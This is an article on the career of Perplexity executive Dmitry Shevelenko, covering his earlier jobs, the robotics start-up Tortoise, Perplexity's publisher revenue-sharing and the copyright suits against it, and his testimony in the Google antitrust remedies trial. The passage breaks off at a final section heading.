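# Dmitry Shevelenko: career and work as Perplexity's chief business officer

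## Education and career up to joining Perplexity

Dmitry Shevelenko is the chief business officer of Perplexity, which sells an AI search service and, more recently, AI agents that use software and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks for a user. A chief business officer usually leads a company's commercial growth, mainly through partnerships and sales. Shevelenko's background is in business development, which means finding, negotiating and maintaining deals with other companies. He did business development or product work at Facebook, the news reader Pulse, LinkedIn and Uber, then co-founded Tortoise, a robotics company that did not survive.

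Aravind Srinivas, Denis Yarats, Johnny Ho and Andy Konwinski founded Perplexity in 2022, according to Contrary Research. Its first product was an answer engine, which writes an answer from web pages and cites them instead of returning a list of links as a search engine does. Shevelenko explained how it works in a 2024 RELAYTO podcast episode, *Balancing Act*. The episode is imperfect evidence because the host is his brother, Alex Shevelenko, and the transcript is machine-generated. He said the software splits a question into many narrower queries, looks for reputable pages in Perplexity's own index of the web, and extracts the useful parts. A large language model (the kind of AI that writes text) then summarizes them. The whole process has to take under two seconds. The sources appear before the answer so that readers can judge them and have something to look at while they wait.

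When S&P Global Market Intelligence (2024) interviewed Shevelenko on a podcast that May, Perplexity had a free tier, a "pro" tier with more advanced models, and an enterprise tier that added security controls for employers. In 2026, he explained on another podcast, The Deep View, how Perplexity had turned from an answer engine into a platform for agents.

### Columbia, Facebook, Pulse and LinkedIn

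Shevelenko has a bachelor's degree in anthropology from Columbia University. Facebook appeared while he was an undergraduate, and he told his brother that its effect on social life at college drew him to it. He still used his degree when he sold snacks from robots. According to the notes for *From Lawnmower Tech to Mobile Remote Controlled Robot Stores*, an episode of the retail podcast Up Next In Commerce, his interest in how people behave was a key to how he understood customers.

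His published biographies leave out the dates of his time at Facebook. Alex Shevelenko's introduction has the site growing from 80 million users to 800 million while his brother worked there, which would fit roughly 2008 to 2011. The fullest job description comes from a staff directory, The Org's *Dmitry Shevelenko*. He managed strategic partnerships in payments, and he led the "India Landing Team" that set up Facebook's advertising operations in Hyderabad. (The podcast transcript has this as the "lending team", a fair sample of what the machine did to the conversation.)

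One of the partners was Zynga, which made games that people played inside Facebook. According to the notes for the Paradigm Shift podcast episode *Building remote controlled mobile vending machines* (2022), on which Shevelenko was the guest, he managed that partnership from its early days until Zynga became Facebook's largest single source of revenue in 2009 and 2010. This is a big claim, and its source is a podcast's publicity for its own guest.

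At Pulse, a news app for phones and tablets, he was vice president of product and head of monetization. LinkedIn bought Pulse, and Shevelenko moved into product management there, again working on revenue from consumers.

Later summaries don't distinguish between the kinds of work he did in these jobs. The investment bank Lazard's *Notice of Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026) says he held "product leadership roles" at both LinkedIn and Meta (formerly Facebook). The podcast biography in Summation's *Perplexity Chief Business Officer Dmitry Shevelenko* describes both as business development jobs. According to The Org's more detailed list, his work at Facebook was mostly in partnerships, while his work at Pulse and LinkedIn was in product.

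### Uber and the purchase of JUMP

Shevelenko's years at Uber are easier to check. Lazard dates them from 2014 to 2018, using information he supplied. Smart Cities Dive also reported in 2019 that he had left Uber in 2018, after leading mobility partnerships there. The notes to a podcast for ride-hailing drivers, The Rideshare Guy's *How Uber Got Into Micromobility with Tortoise Founder Dmitry Shevelenko*, say he spent four years as director of business development.

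At Uber, Shevelenko worked on transport other than cars with drivers. Employbl's company profile *Tortoise* credits him with Uber's first deals with the car-sharing service Getaround, the transit-ticketing company Masabi and the bike-share company JUMP. Reporters have followed only the JUMP deal closely. The best account is Vice's *How Uber Turned a Promising Bikeshare Company Into Literal Garbage*, which draws on interviews with Shevelenko and a dozen former JUMP employees.

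In the summer of 2017 JUMP, then still trading as Social Bicycles, was short of money and looking for investors. Uber invited two JUMP employees to show off their electric bike. They rode it to Uber's headquarters in San Francisco, where Shevelenko and a colleague, Jahan Khanna, test-rode it. Shevelenko compared it to using an iPhone for the first time. Other electric bikes he had tried jolted the rider when the motor cut in, but this one matched its power to how hard the rider was pedaling.

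The business case was that electric bikes would take some trips away from Uber's cars, but mainly short city trips, which lost money anyway. At rush hour in a dense city, a bike would be both faster and cheaper than a car. Shevelenko also thought JUMP was a year ahead of every other dockless electric bike, so competitors would not easily catch up if Uber funded it.

Uber partnered with JUMP before buying it. Uber introduced JUMP to a venture capital firm that kept the bike company in business, and early in 2018 it added JUMP's bikes to its app (Vice dates this to January, Fortune to February). Uber bought JUMP on April 9. Fortune's *Uber buys dockless bike share Jump* (2018) reported that the two companies had not disclosed the terms, and Vice later put the price at close to $200 million.

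Uber's purchase of JUMP went badly. Former employees told Vice that Uber flooded the streets with bikes, hired people faster than it could use them and left local mechanics without spare parts. Two years after the purchase, Uber passed JUMP on to the scooter company Lime, and someone filmed thousands of the bikes being crushed. Shevelenko probably had little to do with how Uber ran JUMP. Zonebourse's *Dmitry Shevelenko*, a financial directory entry, lists him as leaving Uber in June 2018, about two months after the purchase. That was also roughly when Uber put a longtime executive in charge of the unit, which Vice treats as an early sign of trouble. But Shevelenko was partly responsible for the failed bet that a head start and Uber's money would be hard to beat. Many of the former employees still thought that selling had been right, since JUMP might otherwise have died sooner.

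Shevelenko still held this theory in March 2022. In a TechCrunch interview that month, which bcnewes reposted in *Tortoise co-founder Dmitry Shevelenko* (2022), he argued that Uber and Lyft both lose when they use discounts to compete for customers one trip at a time. He said a company wins by signing customers up for a year, and that such a subscription needs to include bikes, rentals and transit because demand for car rides fluctuates while overall demand for transportation stays constant.

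### Tortoise: scooters, deliveries, vending machines

After leaving Uber, he advised start-ups, then founded Tortoise with David Graham, an engineer with a background in robotics and vision systems. Zonebourse dates the founding to March 2019. Most reports call Shevelenko the company's president, but a few call him chief executive, a title Employbl gives to Graham.

The company first targeted shared electric scooters. Riders left them wherever their trips ended, and every night freelancers, paid per scooter, collected them for charging and redistribution. Hawkins (2019) reported in *Remote-controlled scooters are coming, and Tortoise is (slowly) leading the charge* that this led to fraud, hoarding, damaged scooters and fights in which people occasionally flashed weapons. Customers also could not count on finding a scooter nearby. In Government Technology's *Georgia City to Pilot Autonomous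 Scooters Program*, Shevelenko compared the situation to a taxi service whose drivers have to wait for the next passenger where the last one got out.

Tortoise proposed to drive the empty scooters by remote control. It gave manufacturers free reference designs to build from. Axios' *Next up* listed the extra parts, which added less than $100 to a scooter: two cameras, a processor, a radar chip, a motor on the steering column and robotic training wheels to hold a two-wheeler upright. A human operator in Mexico City would steer the scooter to a charger, a tidier parking place or a customer's door, at less than five miles an hour. Rental companies would pay roughly $50 to $100 per scooter per month, insurance included. Self-driving software was to take over more of the work gradually, but Shevelenko told Hawkins that it was "never going to be fully autonomous". In May 2020 he told Smart Cities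 Dive that even in ten years he would still want human judgment for crossing an intersection.

In Tech Brew's *Micromobility Startup Tortoise Comes Out of Stealth* (2019), Shevelenko spoke of building "an Android" for light electric vehicles, meaning common software for many makers' machines. He told Hawkins that the same software could eventually steer delivery, security and cleaning robots. Eric Paul Dennis, a transportation analyst at the Center for Automotive Research, called the self-riding scooter "the worst new #mobility idea yet". Shevelenko thought regulation was the main obstacle. Most cities had no rules allowing or forbidding what Tortoise was doing.

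One city, the Atlanta suburb of Peachtree Corners, did agree to host a test. Tortoise first announced it for November 2019 and later planned it for mid-March 2020. Then the pandemic arrived, and the pilot began in May 2020 instead, with 100 scooters from the rental company Go X and a planned run of six months, according to Axios' *A scooter will scoot to you in this Georgia town* (2020). In January 2021 Tortoise began a second test, with three-wheeled scooters from the operator Spin.

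By then, the pandemic had sharply reduced demand for scooters and increased demand for delivery, and Tortoise already had cameras, sensors and remote drivers it could use for delivery. Shevelenko told TechCrunch that it "would be malpractice" to pass up this opportunity. Tortoise put its system into sidewalk delivery robots, first for small local shops and then for the grocery chain Albertsons, the logistics company AxleHire and the convenience-store chain KRS.

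Shevelenko told Grocery Dive that wherever a delivery robot was parked, people walked up and started talking to it. Some tried to buy things from it, according to a news report quoted in a forum thread, *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as US pedestrians*. So Tortoise changed direction a second time, announcing on March 4, 2022 that it would turn the robots into vending machines with tap-to-pay checkout. Retail Brew's *A last mile delivery robot company switches gears* (2022) counted 18 retailers at the launch, including a Colorado grocer and a Los Angeles chocolatier. A robot that mostly stands outside a shop is also subject to fewer rules than one that travels along sidewalks.

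Tortoise also changed how it charged. Instead of renting out hardware, it now supplied the robot and software for free and took 10% of sales. Less than two weeks after the launch, Axios' *The first remote-controlled store on wheels* (2022) reported the company's figures of $80 to $100 in sales per hour, 25 times what a fixed vending machine takes. Shevelenko said people were buying $35 boxes of pastries. At that rate, Tortoise's share would have been $8 to $10 an hour, which had to cover the machine, its upkeep and whoever steered it. That might have been enough for a robot that sold steadily all day and seldom needed a driver, but it left very little room for slow periods.

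For some months the news was good. In May the robots were roaming the Mall of America, and the company said that sports venues, airport terminals and supermarkets were interested, according to Axios' *Robot stores-on-wheels are making inroads* (2022). In late July Walmart began using one to sell beef jerky and Kinder chocolate eggs to drivers waiting in the parking lot for online orders. Shevelenko argued that retailers lose impulse purchases when people shop online, and that a robot rolling up to the car could win some back.

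Omni Talk's *Robotics startup Tortoise is testing mobile vending machines* (2022) described Walmart as Tortoise's first large national retail partner. The partnership was a pilot at a single store near Walmart's headquarters in Arkansas. In a statement reproduced in Warehouse Automation's *Walmart testing 'mobile vending robot' by Tortoise*, Walmart said only that it wanted to see whether customers enjoyed the robot and was not considering other uses. The pilot's limited scope is relevant to Shevelenko's later biographies, which name Walmart as a company for which he deployed robots.

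Tortoise had raised about $11 million in all. It is unclear exactly when the company closed. Zonebourse lists his presidency as ending on January 1, 2022, which cannot be right, because Omni Talk was still quoting him as president that August. His presidency must have ended between then and his arrival at Perplexity, apparently in October 2023.

The only account of Tortoise's closure is the one Shevelenko gave his brother. He said the company's prospects disappeared when interest rates rose from near zero and money was no longer cheap. The founders could have raised more on terms that would have greatly reduced their own and earlier investors' shares. They decided this was a poor use of everybody's resources and looked for the best exit available in a difficult market. He did not say what the exit was.

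Shevelenko's first lesson for anyone thinking of founding a hardware company was "don't do hardware", because it is so difficult and requires so much capital. Tortoise had planned to give away designs and make its money from software rather than be a hardware company, but each change of plan left it with more machines of its own to build and pay for. His second lesson was that there is no sense in keeping a company going once its founders no longer believe in it. Tortoise had changed course twice and, he felt, tried everything. He had no regrets, and said that having been a founder made it easy to fit in at Perplexity.

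### Joining Perplexity

The Org says Shevelenko joined Perplexity in October 2023. No firmer date has turned up, and Lazard's proxy statement, which is specific about his time at Uber, doesn't date his move to Perplexity. He joined because he had become "pretty addicted" to the product. As a general rule, he prefers to work on products he already likes using. He had used Facebook, Pulse and Uber before he worked for them, and when he didn't love using something he worked on, that was usually a bad sign for the product.

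Shevelenko also believed a small company could compete with Google. He argued that people had always wanted answers more than links, but for twenty years the technology wasn't good enough to write them. Once it was, Google was at a disadvantage to Perplexity because its users expected links and it had an existing business to protect. He did not think this gave Perplexity much lasting protection from competitors. He saw its advantage as working fast and improving the product daily, so he wanted to keep the company small.

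He gave his earliest detailed account of dealmaking in the same conversation. Perplexity did no paid digital marketing at the time, he said, so partners mattered, and it was already signing up phone carriers. He began by using Perplexity to research the other company's priorities and how it made decisions. In the pitch, he gave a live demonstration and had the other side ask unrehearsed questions. He considered screenshots and videos inadequate because he wanted the partner to see what the product could and couldn't do.

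On deal terms, his motto was to be "long-term greedy, not short-term greedy". He thought a small company dealing with a big one should work out what the big one can gain immediately and what each side wants in the long term, then write the deal so that these align. Tortoise's offer of free robots in return for a tenth of the sales had followed much the same reasoning, as would his later deals with news publishers. The interview is thin evidence of how he negotiates, because his brother did not ask about a deal that had failed or what any partner had been paid.

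### What the job covers

Sources describe Shevelenko's role at Perplexity differently. The Milken Institute says in its speaker biography, *Dmitry Shevelenko*, that he "leads all aspects of the company's business growth", including partnerships with consumer and enterprise companies. Lazard, whose board he joined in September 2025, describes a much broader role. Its website profile, also titled *Dmitry Shevelenko*, describes him as responsible for "all operations of the company". Lazard includes both descriptions in one sentence of its 2026 proxy statement.

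Both descriptions probably come from Shevelenko himself. The Milken Institute says that speakers write their own biographies and that it does not verify them, and Lazard says that its directors provided the information in theirs. Read literally, "all operations" would include engineering and finance, although Perplexity's founders include a chief executive and a chief technology officer. The work reporters have seen him do is narrower. In 2024, for instance, he explained to Digiday why Perplexity had hired a former Uber dealmaker with no advertising background to work with its advertisers. He wanted people with product skills who would build the ad formats together with the brands. The Milken description fits this commercial work better.

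Neither description mentions public policy. A 2025 version of the Milken Institute's *Dmitry Shevelenko* page lists him on a conference panel about the rollout of AI, with "regulation" in its title, but this is slight evidence that policy is part of his job, since executives of all kinds sit on such panels. He knew something about regulators from Tortoise, which needed cities' permission to send riderless scooters down their streets, but there he was a founder seeking approval for his own product.

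## Publishers, advertising and copyright disputes

Shevelenko had been at Perplexity for about eight months when publishers began accusing the company of taking their work. He has said that Perplexity was already preparing a program to pay them. He defended the program publicly, and most of what he has said about journalism dates from its launch.

### The complaints of mid-2024

In June 2024 Forbes complained about Pages, a new Perplexity feature that let users turn answers into something like a web article. One page retold Forbes's reporting on a secretive drone project run by former Google head Eric Schmidt. *Perplexity to share ad revenue with signed-up publishers after flurry of criticism* (Tobitt, 2024) reports that Forbes editor Randall Lane found similar wording, some copied fragments and an illustration from an earlier Forbes story. The only credit was a tiny logo among the sources.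 Perplexity also sent the story to users' phones as a notification and made an AI-generated podcast from it. The YouTube version of the podcast outranked all of Forbes's own coverage of the subject in Google search, Lane wrote in a column quoted in Nieman Lab's *AI search engine Perplexity launches revenue sharing with six news publishers* (2024). Forbes threatened to sue.

A week later Wired reported that Perplexity was evading robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should not access. Compliance is voluntary. Wired also found that Perplexity sometimes summarized its stories inaccurately and barely credited them. Condé Nast, which owns Wired, reportedly sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter.

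Shevelenko replied in a round of interviews in late July. He told Editor & Publisher that the drone page had reworded reporting by Forbes and others, and that calling it plagiarism had no merit. Perplexity had made the sources more prominent within 24 hours, and within a week it had instructed the software to name in the text any source it relied on heavily. The company eventually took the page down. He told Tobitt that Pages was an experiment that "nobody really uses or looks at", although the company had pushed a page to people's phones.

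His answer to Wired was more technical. He told Albergotti (2024), in *Perplexity announces revenue sharing deal with publishers*, that Perplexity used one internet address for its crawler, the program that collects pages in advance, and others when someone pasted in a link and asked for that page. Perplexity did not count those requests as crawling. After Wired's story, it stopped opening pasted links to sites that had opted out. Shevelenko also told Tobitt that Perplexity's index would no longer hold any text from those sites but might still hold a summary, so a publisher that opted out could still find its reporting in an answer.

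The restriction on pasted links doesn't seem to have lasted. By May 2026 CNN was quoting Perplexity's admission that the program it uses to fetch pages for users "generally ignores robots.txt rules", according to PPC Land (2026).

Shevelenko's broader defense was fair use, the US doctrine under which courts permit some copying of copyrighted work without permission, after weighing factors such as the copying's purpose, the amount copied and the harm to the original's market. He told Digiday (*Perplexity's new rev-share publisher program is live*) that Perplexity takes facts from articles to answer questions and doesn't train its own AI model on the writing, so it needs no license. Copyright does not cover facts, so this is a good argument when an answer borrows a date or a number. It weakens as the answer reproduces more of the article's wording. It also doesn't settle whether Perplexity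 may copy whole articles to find facts in them.

### How the Publishers' Program paid

Perplexity launched its Publishers' Program on July 30, 2024. The first partners were Time, Der Spiegel, Fortune, Entrepreneur, The Texas Tribune and Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com. Shevelenko said the program was neither a legal strategy nor a response to bad press. According to him, talks had started in January, and the complaints had delayed a launch planned for June. A Forbes spokesperson partly corroborated this account, saying Perplexity had approached Forbes with a proposal "several months ago".

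The program was a revenue share, an agreement to pay a partner a fixed percentage of the money earned with its help. The money was to come from advertising, which Perplexity did not yet sell. Perplexity already suggested follow-up questions below each answer, and brands would pay to add their own. In S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Perplexity AI aims to move search past links to provide answers* (2024), Shevelenko gave the example of someone researching handbags who sees a question about why Chanel has such enduring appeal. The brand would pay each time its question appeared, whether or not anyone clicked. If the answer above it cited a partner's article, the partner would get its percentage.

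He called the cited article the "atomic unit" of the arrangement. An answer that cited two articles from one publisher would earn that publisher twice the commission. He would not disclose the percentage but said it had at least two digits. All partners started at the same rate, and the first group would keep it if Perplexity offered later partners less.

To use invented figures, suppose a brand pays $20 per thousand appearances, or 2 cents each, and a publisher receives 10% of that for each of its articles cited. An answer cites two articles from a magazine and one from a newspaper, both partners. The magazine gets 0.4 cents, the newspaper gets 0.2 cents and Perplexity keeps 1.4 cents. A million such answers would earn the magazine $4,000 and the newspaper $2,000. To earn $1 million, the newspaper would need 500 million such answers, equal to the number of questions Perplexity answered in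 2023.

The rule also can't work quite as Shevelenko described it. He didn't mention a cap, and at 10% per article, an answer citing ten partner articles would use up everything the brand had paid.

Partners also got a year of Perplexity's enterprise product for their staff, data on which of their articles appeared in answers, and tools for building an answer engine on their own sites. They were not ranked higher in search results. Automattic's deal covered bloggers on WordPress.com, who could opt out, but excluded the company's premium hosting customers and the local newsrooms on its Newspack service.

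### The case for it, and who stayed out

Shevelenko liked to compare Perplexity with Google. In Engadget's *Perplexity will put ads in its AI search engine*, he said Perplexity's share was "certainly a lot more than Google's revenue share with publishers, which is zero". The comparison leaves out why publishers let Google index their pages: it sends readers to their sites, where they can show their own ads and sell subscriptions. CNN later cited a study finding that AI bots send about 96% less traffic than Google search does. Perplexity's advertising business was small, so publishers would need a very large share of its revenue to make up for that difference in traffic. Shevelenko told Tobitt that he saw no sign of lost traffic and that the revenue share would more than cover any loss, but he gave no figures for either claim.

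Shevelenko made a stronger argument about OpenAI, which he said was paying large sums to the biggest publishers because they could afford to sue, while everybody else got nothing. Perplexity's offer was open to small publishers, and The Texas Tribune's chief executive, Sonal Shah, told Nieman Lab that direct revenue mattered to a nonprofit that pays to produce journalism and doesn't charge readers for it. Shevelenko also thought Perplexity needed publishers to survive, since its answers would get worse if nobody was paid to find new facts.

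Shevelenko told Editor & Publisher that Perplexity's investors would naturally have preferred to keep all the advertising money, and that it was easier to get them to accept sharing it before any came in than after they had grown used to having all of it. He described the same long-term approach when discussing his other deals, but here it also meant asking publishers to sign up for a percentage of advertising income that did not yet exist.

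Several publishers weren't persuaded by Perplexity's offer. Forbes said it "significantly undervalued" its journalism and its brand. Shevelenko said four or five others had been close to joining but held back after the Forbes and Wired stories, partly because they feared a revolt by their own journalists. Toshit Panigrahi, who founded TollBit, a company that sells publishers an alternative way to charge AI firms for content, accurately told Engadget that publishers were handing over their work now in the hope that Perplexity could build an advertising business later. Shevelenko replied that the holdouts had nothing to lose and that a legal letter "does not preclude us sending you checks".

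Shevelenko had hoped to have 30 publishers by the end of 2024. In December Perplexity announced 14 more, including The Independent, the Los Angeles Times and the Spanish group Prisa, bringing the total to about 20, including the launch partners.

By then the program had its own manager, Jessica Chan, who had built similar programs at LinkedIn and became head of publisher partnerships that September. Shevelenko had defended the original terms and, by his own account, had worked to win over the wary first partners. After her appointment, Chan expanded the program and spoke for it. She was still the only person on her team in August 2025, when publishing executives complained to Digiday that Perplexity didn't answer their messages.

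### Selling ads, then subscriptions

The ads appeared in November 2024, about two months late. Shevelenko had described the sponsored question publicly in May, and he supervised Andrew Beck, the former Uber colleague who recruited the first advertisers. Digiday's *Here's what you need to know about Perplexity's Andrew Beck* lists Indeed, Whole Foods Market and the agencies Universal McCann and PMG as early customers. Perplexity charged for appearances instead of clicks because it wasn't trying to send people to other sites. That made sense for brands that wanted attention, but less so for publishers that depend on visits.

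Shevelenko had promised S&P Global that a sponsored question would get the same answer as if a user had thought of it, but Digiday described the answers as approved by the advertiser. If Digiday's description was right, the ads were already a problem for a company that marketed its answers as accurate.

That December, Chan said in Digiday's *Q&A with Jessica Chan, Perplexity's head of publisher partnerships* that publishers were starting to see money come in. Eight months later, in Digiday's *How Perplexity's new revenue model works*, an interview about a second way of paying publishers, she confirmed that checks had gone out. She would not say for how much, only that "it's not a humongous number yet".

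This was Comet Plus, announced in August 2025 and named after Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI assistant. Subscribers would pay $5 a month, and publishers would get 80% of it. Perplexity would keep the rest for computing costs, according to Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut*. Each publisher's share would depend on how often people visited its sites in Comet, how often Comet cited it in answers and how often the assistant used its work to complete a task. Chan would not say how much each kind of use counted.

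Perplexity initially set aside $42.5 million, partly from its more expensive Pro and Max subscriptions, which now included Comet Plus. This was a real improvement on a share of future ads, but the amount is a poor measure of demand for the product. At $4 per subscriber per month, generating that much in a year would take almost 900,000 subscribers. For *Here are the hurdles to Perplexity's pitch as the publisher-friendly LLM*, Digiday asked eight members of the existing program what they were earning; five declined to answer and two did not reply.

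### The lawsuits

News Corp was the first large publisher to sue Perplexity. Its subsidiaries the New York Post and Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, filed the case in October 2024. In August 2025 a judge refused to dismiss it or move it to California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can't Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) still listed the case as pending at the end of August 2026.

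Others followed, mostly in the same New York court:

- **Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster** sued in September 2025. Perplexity asked the judge that November to remove the claim over its answers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025).
- **The Chicago Tribune and The New York Times** sued on December 4 and 5, 2025. The latest known step is Perplexity's combined motion to dismiss parts of both cases, covered in MLex's *Perplexity AI moves to dismiss LLM output claims* (2026) in April.
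- **CNN** sued on May 28, 2026, over more than 17,000 stories, videos and other works. Perplexity has asked the court to cut the case down, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*.
- **Nikkei and Asahi Shimbun**, two Japanese media groups, sued jointly in August 2025. A third, Yomiuri Shimbun, has also taken legal action, CNN (2026) reported. No ruling has turned up in any of the Japanese cases.

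Reddit, a discussion site rather than a news publisher, sued Perplexity in October 2025, accusing it of using outside companies to collect Reddit posts from Google's search results. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the judge has let the case go ahead, finding it plausible that Perplexity conspired to get around access controls.

None of these rulings decides whether Perplexity's use of articles is fair. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the court hearing publishers' claims against OpenAI had also not ruled on fair use by early November 2026. Shevelenko's 2024 claim that there was "loads of legal precedent" for Perplexity's position therefore remains untested on fair use.

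In court, Perplexity has kept Shevelenko's argument about facts and added others. It told the judge in the Dow Jones case that copying material to build a searchable database has long been fair use. Against the Times and the Tribune, it argued that they had sued over 3,240 works but given only 11 examples of answers resembling their work. It also argued that users who type prompts designed to extract an article do the copying, not Perplexity. Bloomberg Law's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI* (2026) describes these defenses. Shevelenko had answered Wired in much the same way, telling Tobitt that anyone who tries to make a language model say foolish things will succeed.

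CNN's case is harder to answer this way because it alleges that Perplexity copied wording, not only facts. According to CNN, Comet's assistant reproduced text from a paywalled CNN article, and one of Perplexity's paid developer tools returned an entire article word for word. Lawyers at Knobbe Martens point out that ordinary people have an obvious reason to try prompts that get them past a paywall, so such prompts are difficult to dismiss as a trick by the plaintiff.

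CNN had also nearly become a partner. CNN's *Complaint* (2026) describes preliminary terms for joining Comet Plus, effective October 1, 2025. Perplexity advertised the agreement the next day. The two sides ended the arrangement on November 24 after failing to agree, partly over how much CNN material Perplexity could use in its answers. Knobbe Martens thinks this could badly damage a fair use defense. Courts consider whether copying harms the market for the original, and a company's attempt to buy a license helps show that a market for licenses exists. By the same logic, the Publishers' Program could become evidence against Perplexity, although Shevelenko always maintained that paying publishers was a choice and not an admission. CNN, the Times and the Tribune all mention the program in their complaints.

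CNN's account of the failed deal quotes Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, and names its head of legal, but doesn't mention Shevelenko. Jesse Dwyer, the company's communications chief, gave its public reply, "You can't copyright facts."

### The end of advertising

Perplexity gave up its advertising business in February 2026, saying that ads erode trust in AI, according to Playwire's *Perplexity Ditches Ads Business; Agentic Commerce Wars Heat Up* (2026). Shevelenko said on the Big Technology podcast that May (transcribed in StationLM's *AI Agents*, 2026) that Perplexity's main selling point is accuracy, and that it is "really hard to reinforce that to users" with ads running beside the answer.

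This was a big change for Shevelenko, who two years earlier had called advertising Perplexity's "big business model". Even then, he told S&P Global that he wanted users to prefer the version with ads, which he admitted was "a very high bar". His explanation is believable, but there was also a commercial reason. Sacra's *Perplexity Targets Prosumer Work Against Claude*, an investor analysis, argues that Perplexity had too few users to compete with Google and ChatGPT in mass-market search, and could earn far more from people who pay for an agent to do their work.

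Publishers in the original program were entitled to a percentage of the advertising revenue from each page that cited them, but there was no longer any advertising revenue to share. Some of their contracts may still have had years to run. The first partners' free year of Perplexity's enterprise product would have ended in mid-2025 unless Perplexity renewed it.

Shevelenko had told Digiday at the launch that the terms wouldn't matter if Perplexity failed, and that publishers would share in its success if it didn't. He didn't allow for Perplexity succeeding without advertising. By his account, its recurring revenue more than doubled in the first months of 2026 with no advertising, and the 2024 formula gave publishers no share of that revenue. Comet Plus could have passed some of it on, because its first pool of money drew on Pro and Max subscriptions. No figure has turned up for what either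 program paid, in total or to any one publisher.

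## Phone partnerships and testimony in the Google case

While Jessica Chan ran the publisher program, Shevelenko worked mostly on getting Perplexity's app onto phones. In April 2025 he testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that he spent 75% of his time seeking distribution deals with phone makers and wireless carriers. He blamed Google's contracts for making those deals hard to get.

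### Why Perplexity wanted to be on phones

Perplexity was small compared with its competitors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) includes Google's estimates that, in late March 2025, Perplexity received about 30 million queries a day, Google's Gemini app received 140 million, and ChatGPT received 1.2 billion. A phone maker can put an app in front of millions of people who would not have looked for it.

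Perplexity gave distribution partnerships priority over raising money. The Justice Department's *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) quotes an internal email from December 2023 saying the company wasn't actively looking for capital but would consider an investment if it could develop "a game-changing distribution partnership". Government lawyers cited the email as evidence that Perplexity had turned investors away because it couldn't get distribution, but that claim goes further than the quoted passage supports.

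The simplest kind of deal is preloading, which means installing an app on a phone before it is sold, without necessarily making it the default. The owner still has to notice the app and open it. Being the default assistant, the AI assistant that a phone opens unless its owner changes the setting, is worth much more. On a new Android phone, holding down a side button opens the default assistant. The default also gets wider permissions, so it can send instructions to other apps. Shevelenko testified that becoming the default would bring Perplexity more users and drive its growth.

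Even if Perplexity were the default assistant, Android users would have to press a button to call it up, while they can call up Google's assistant by saying "Hey Google".

### Motorola, Samsung and the carriers

By the time Shevelenko testified, Perplexity had signed one agreement to preload its assistant, with Motorola, and was negotiating another with a different company. Motorola makes roughly one in ten smartphones sold in the United States. Under the non-exclusive agreement, it would preload Perplexity on some new phones, but on the second screen instead of the home screen and without a wake word. Google's Sameer Samat testified to a slightly better arrangement, in which Motorola's own assistant, Moto AI, would include both Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot and would open with a dedicated button.

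Perplexity was also in talks with Samsung, according to Bloomberg. Google had already been paying Samsung since January 2025, under a three-year contract, to make Gemini the assistant that opens with the side button or a spoken command. The contract let Samsung work with other AI companies and put their products elsewhere on the phone, but Perplexity could not match Google's payments. An internal Google presentation from September 2024 projected that a Gemini deal with Samsung would produce a three-year operating loss of $2.8 billion, almost a third of Perplexity's valuation that December.

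Shevelenko had no deal with a US carrier. He had told his brother in 2024 that Perplexity was already signing up phone carriers, so those carriers were presumably in other countries.

### The case against Google

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and carriers billions of dollars to make its search engine the default, and about half of all US searches went through defaults covered by these contracts. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. A trial to decide the remedies opened on April 21, 2025. The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, stop paying for defaults and share search data with competitors. It also wanted the remedies to cover AI products, so that Google couldn't monopolize AI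 assistants as it had monopolized search.

### What Shevelenko told the court

The Justice Department subpoenaed Shevelenko and called him as a witness on April 23. He said he had not wanted to testify because he feared retribution from Google. Lauren Feiner, whose report for The Verge was reposted by BusinessGhana as *Perplexity wants to buy Chrome if Google has to sell it*, thought he seemed well prepared for a reluctant witness. He had announced his testimony on LinkedIn two days before he testified.

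His main example was Motorola. He said Perplexity would not be Motorola's default assistant "despite both parties wanting it to be", because Motorola could not get out of its obligations to Google. Perplexity and Motorola had "tried every creative workaround". Talks with another phone maker, whose name the court withheld, kept "hitting a wall" because that company was afraid of losing its share of Google's revenue.

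Shevelenko testified that Google's contracts were like a "gun to your head", according to *Google blocked Motorola use of Perplexity AI, witness testifies*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. If a phone maker or carrier did anything Google disliked, Google could cut off an important source of that company's income. Perplexity could not simply offer to replace that income, because Google was so much bigger.

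This testimony was self-interested, but evidence from other companies supports much of it. One distributor wanted a deal with Perplexity but held back because it feared breaching its Google contract. The instruction inside Motorola was to "make absolutely sure that nothing forces us to have Gemini as the default assistant". Microsoft tried to get Copilot onto Motorola's Razr phones, but according to a document in evidence, Google stepped in with "a significant financial offer" and Motorola canceled.

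On April 17, six days before Shevelenko testified, Google sent Motorola a letter waiving the contract's requirements for Google Assistant and confirming that Motorola could work with rival assistants. Shevelenko was probably right about why the negotiations had gone as they did, but by the time he testified, Google had dropped at least some of the terms he was complaining about. It is unclear whether Motorola could still have changed its plans for the phones it was about to sell.

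Shevelenko also described switching assistants without a phone maker's help, calling Android's settings a "jungle gym". He said changing one phone's default from Gemini to Perplexity had taken him 10 to 15 minutes, with help from one of the company's IT staff. His experience is a poor measure of the difficulty, since he admitted that he was a longtime iPhone user. According to Perplexity's own blog post that week, summarized by MLex (2025), a related setting, the default search engine, was four or five clicks from the home screen. The post's more important point was that most people don't know they can change it.

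He said that none of Perplexity's partnerships would have happened without the government's lawsuit, and that phone makers, carriers and browser companies were willing to talk because Google was "under pressure". The waiver letter is good evidence for this, since Google sent similar letters to AT&T and Verizon at the same time, just before the hearing. It is less clear why an American lawsuit would explain any deals Perplexity had already signed with carriers abroad.

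### Against a breakup, but willing to buy Chrome

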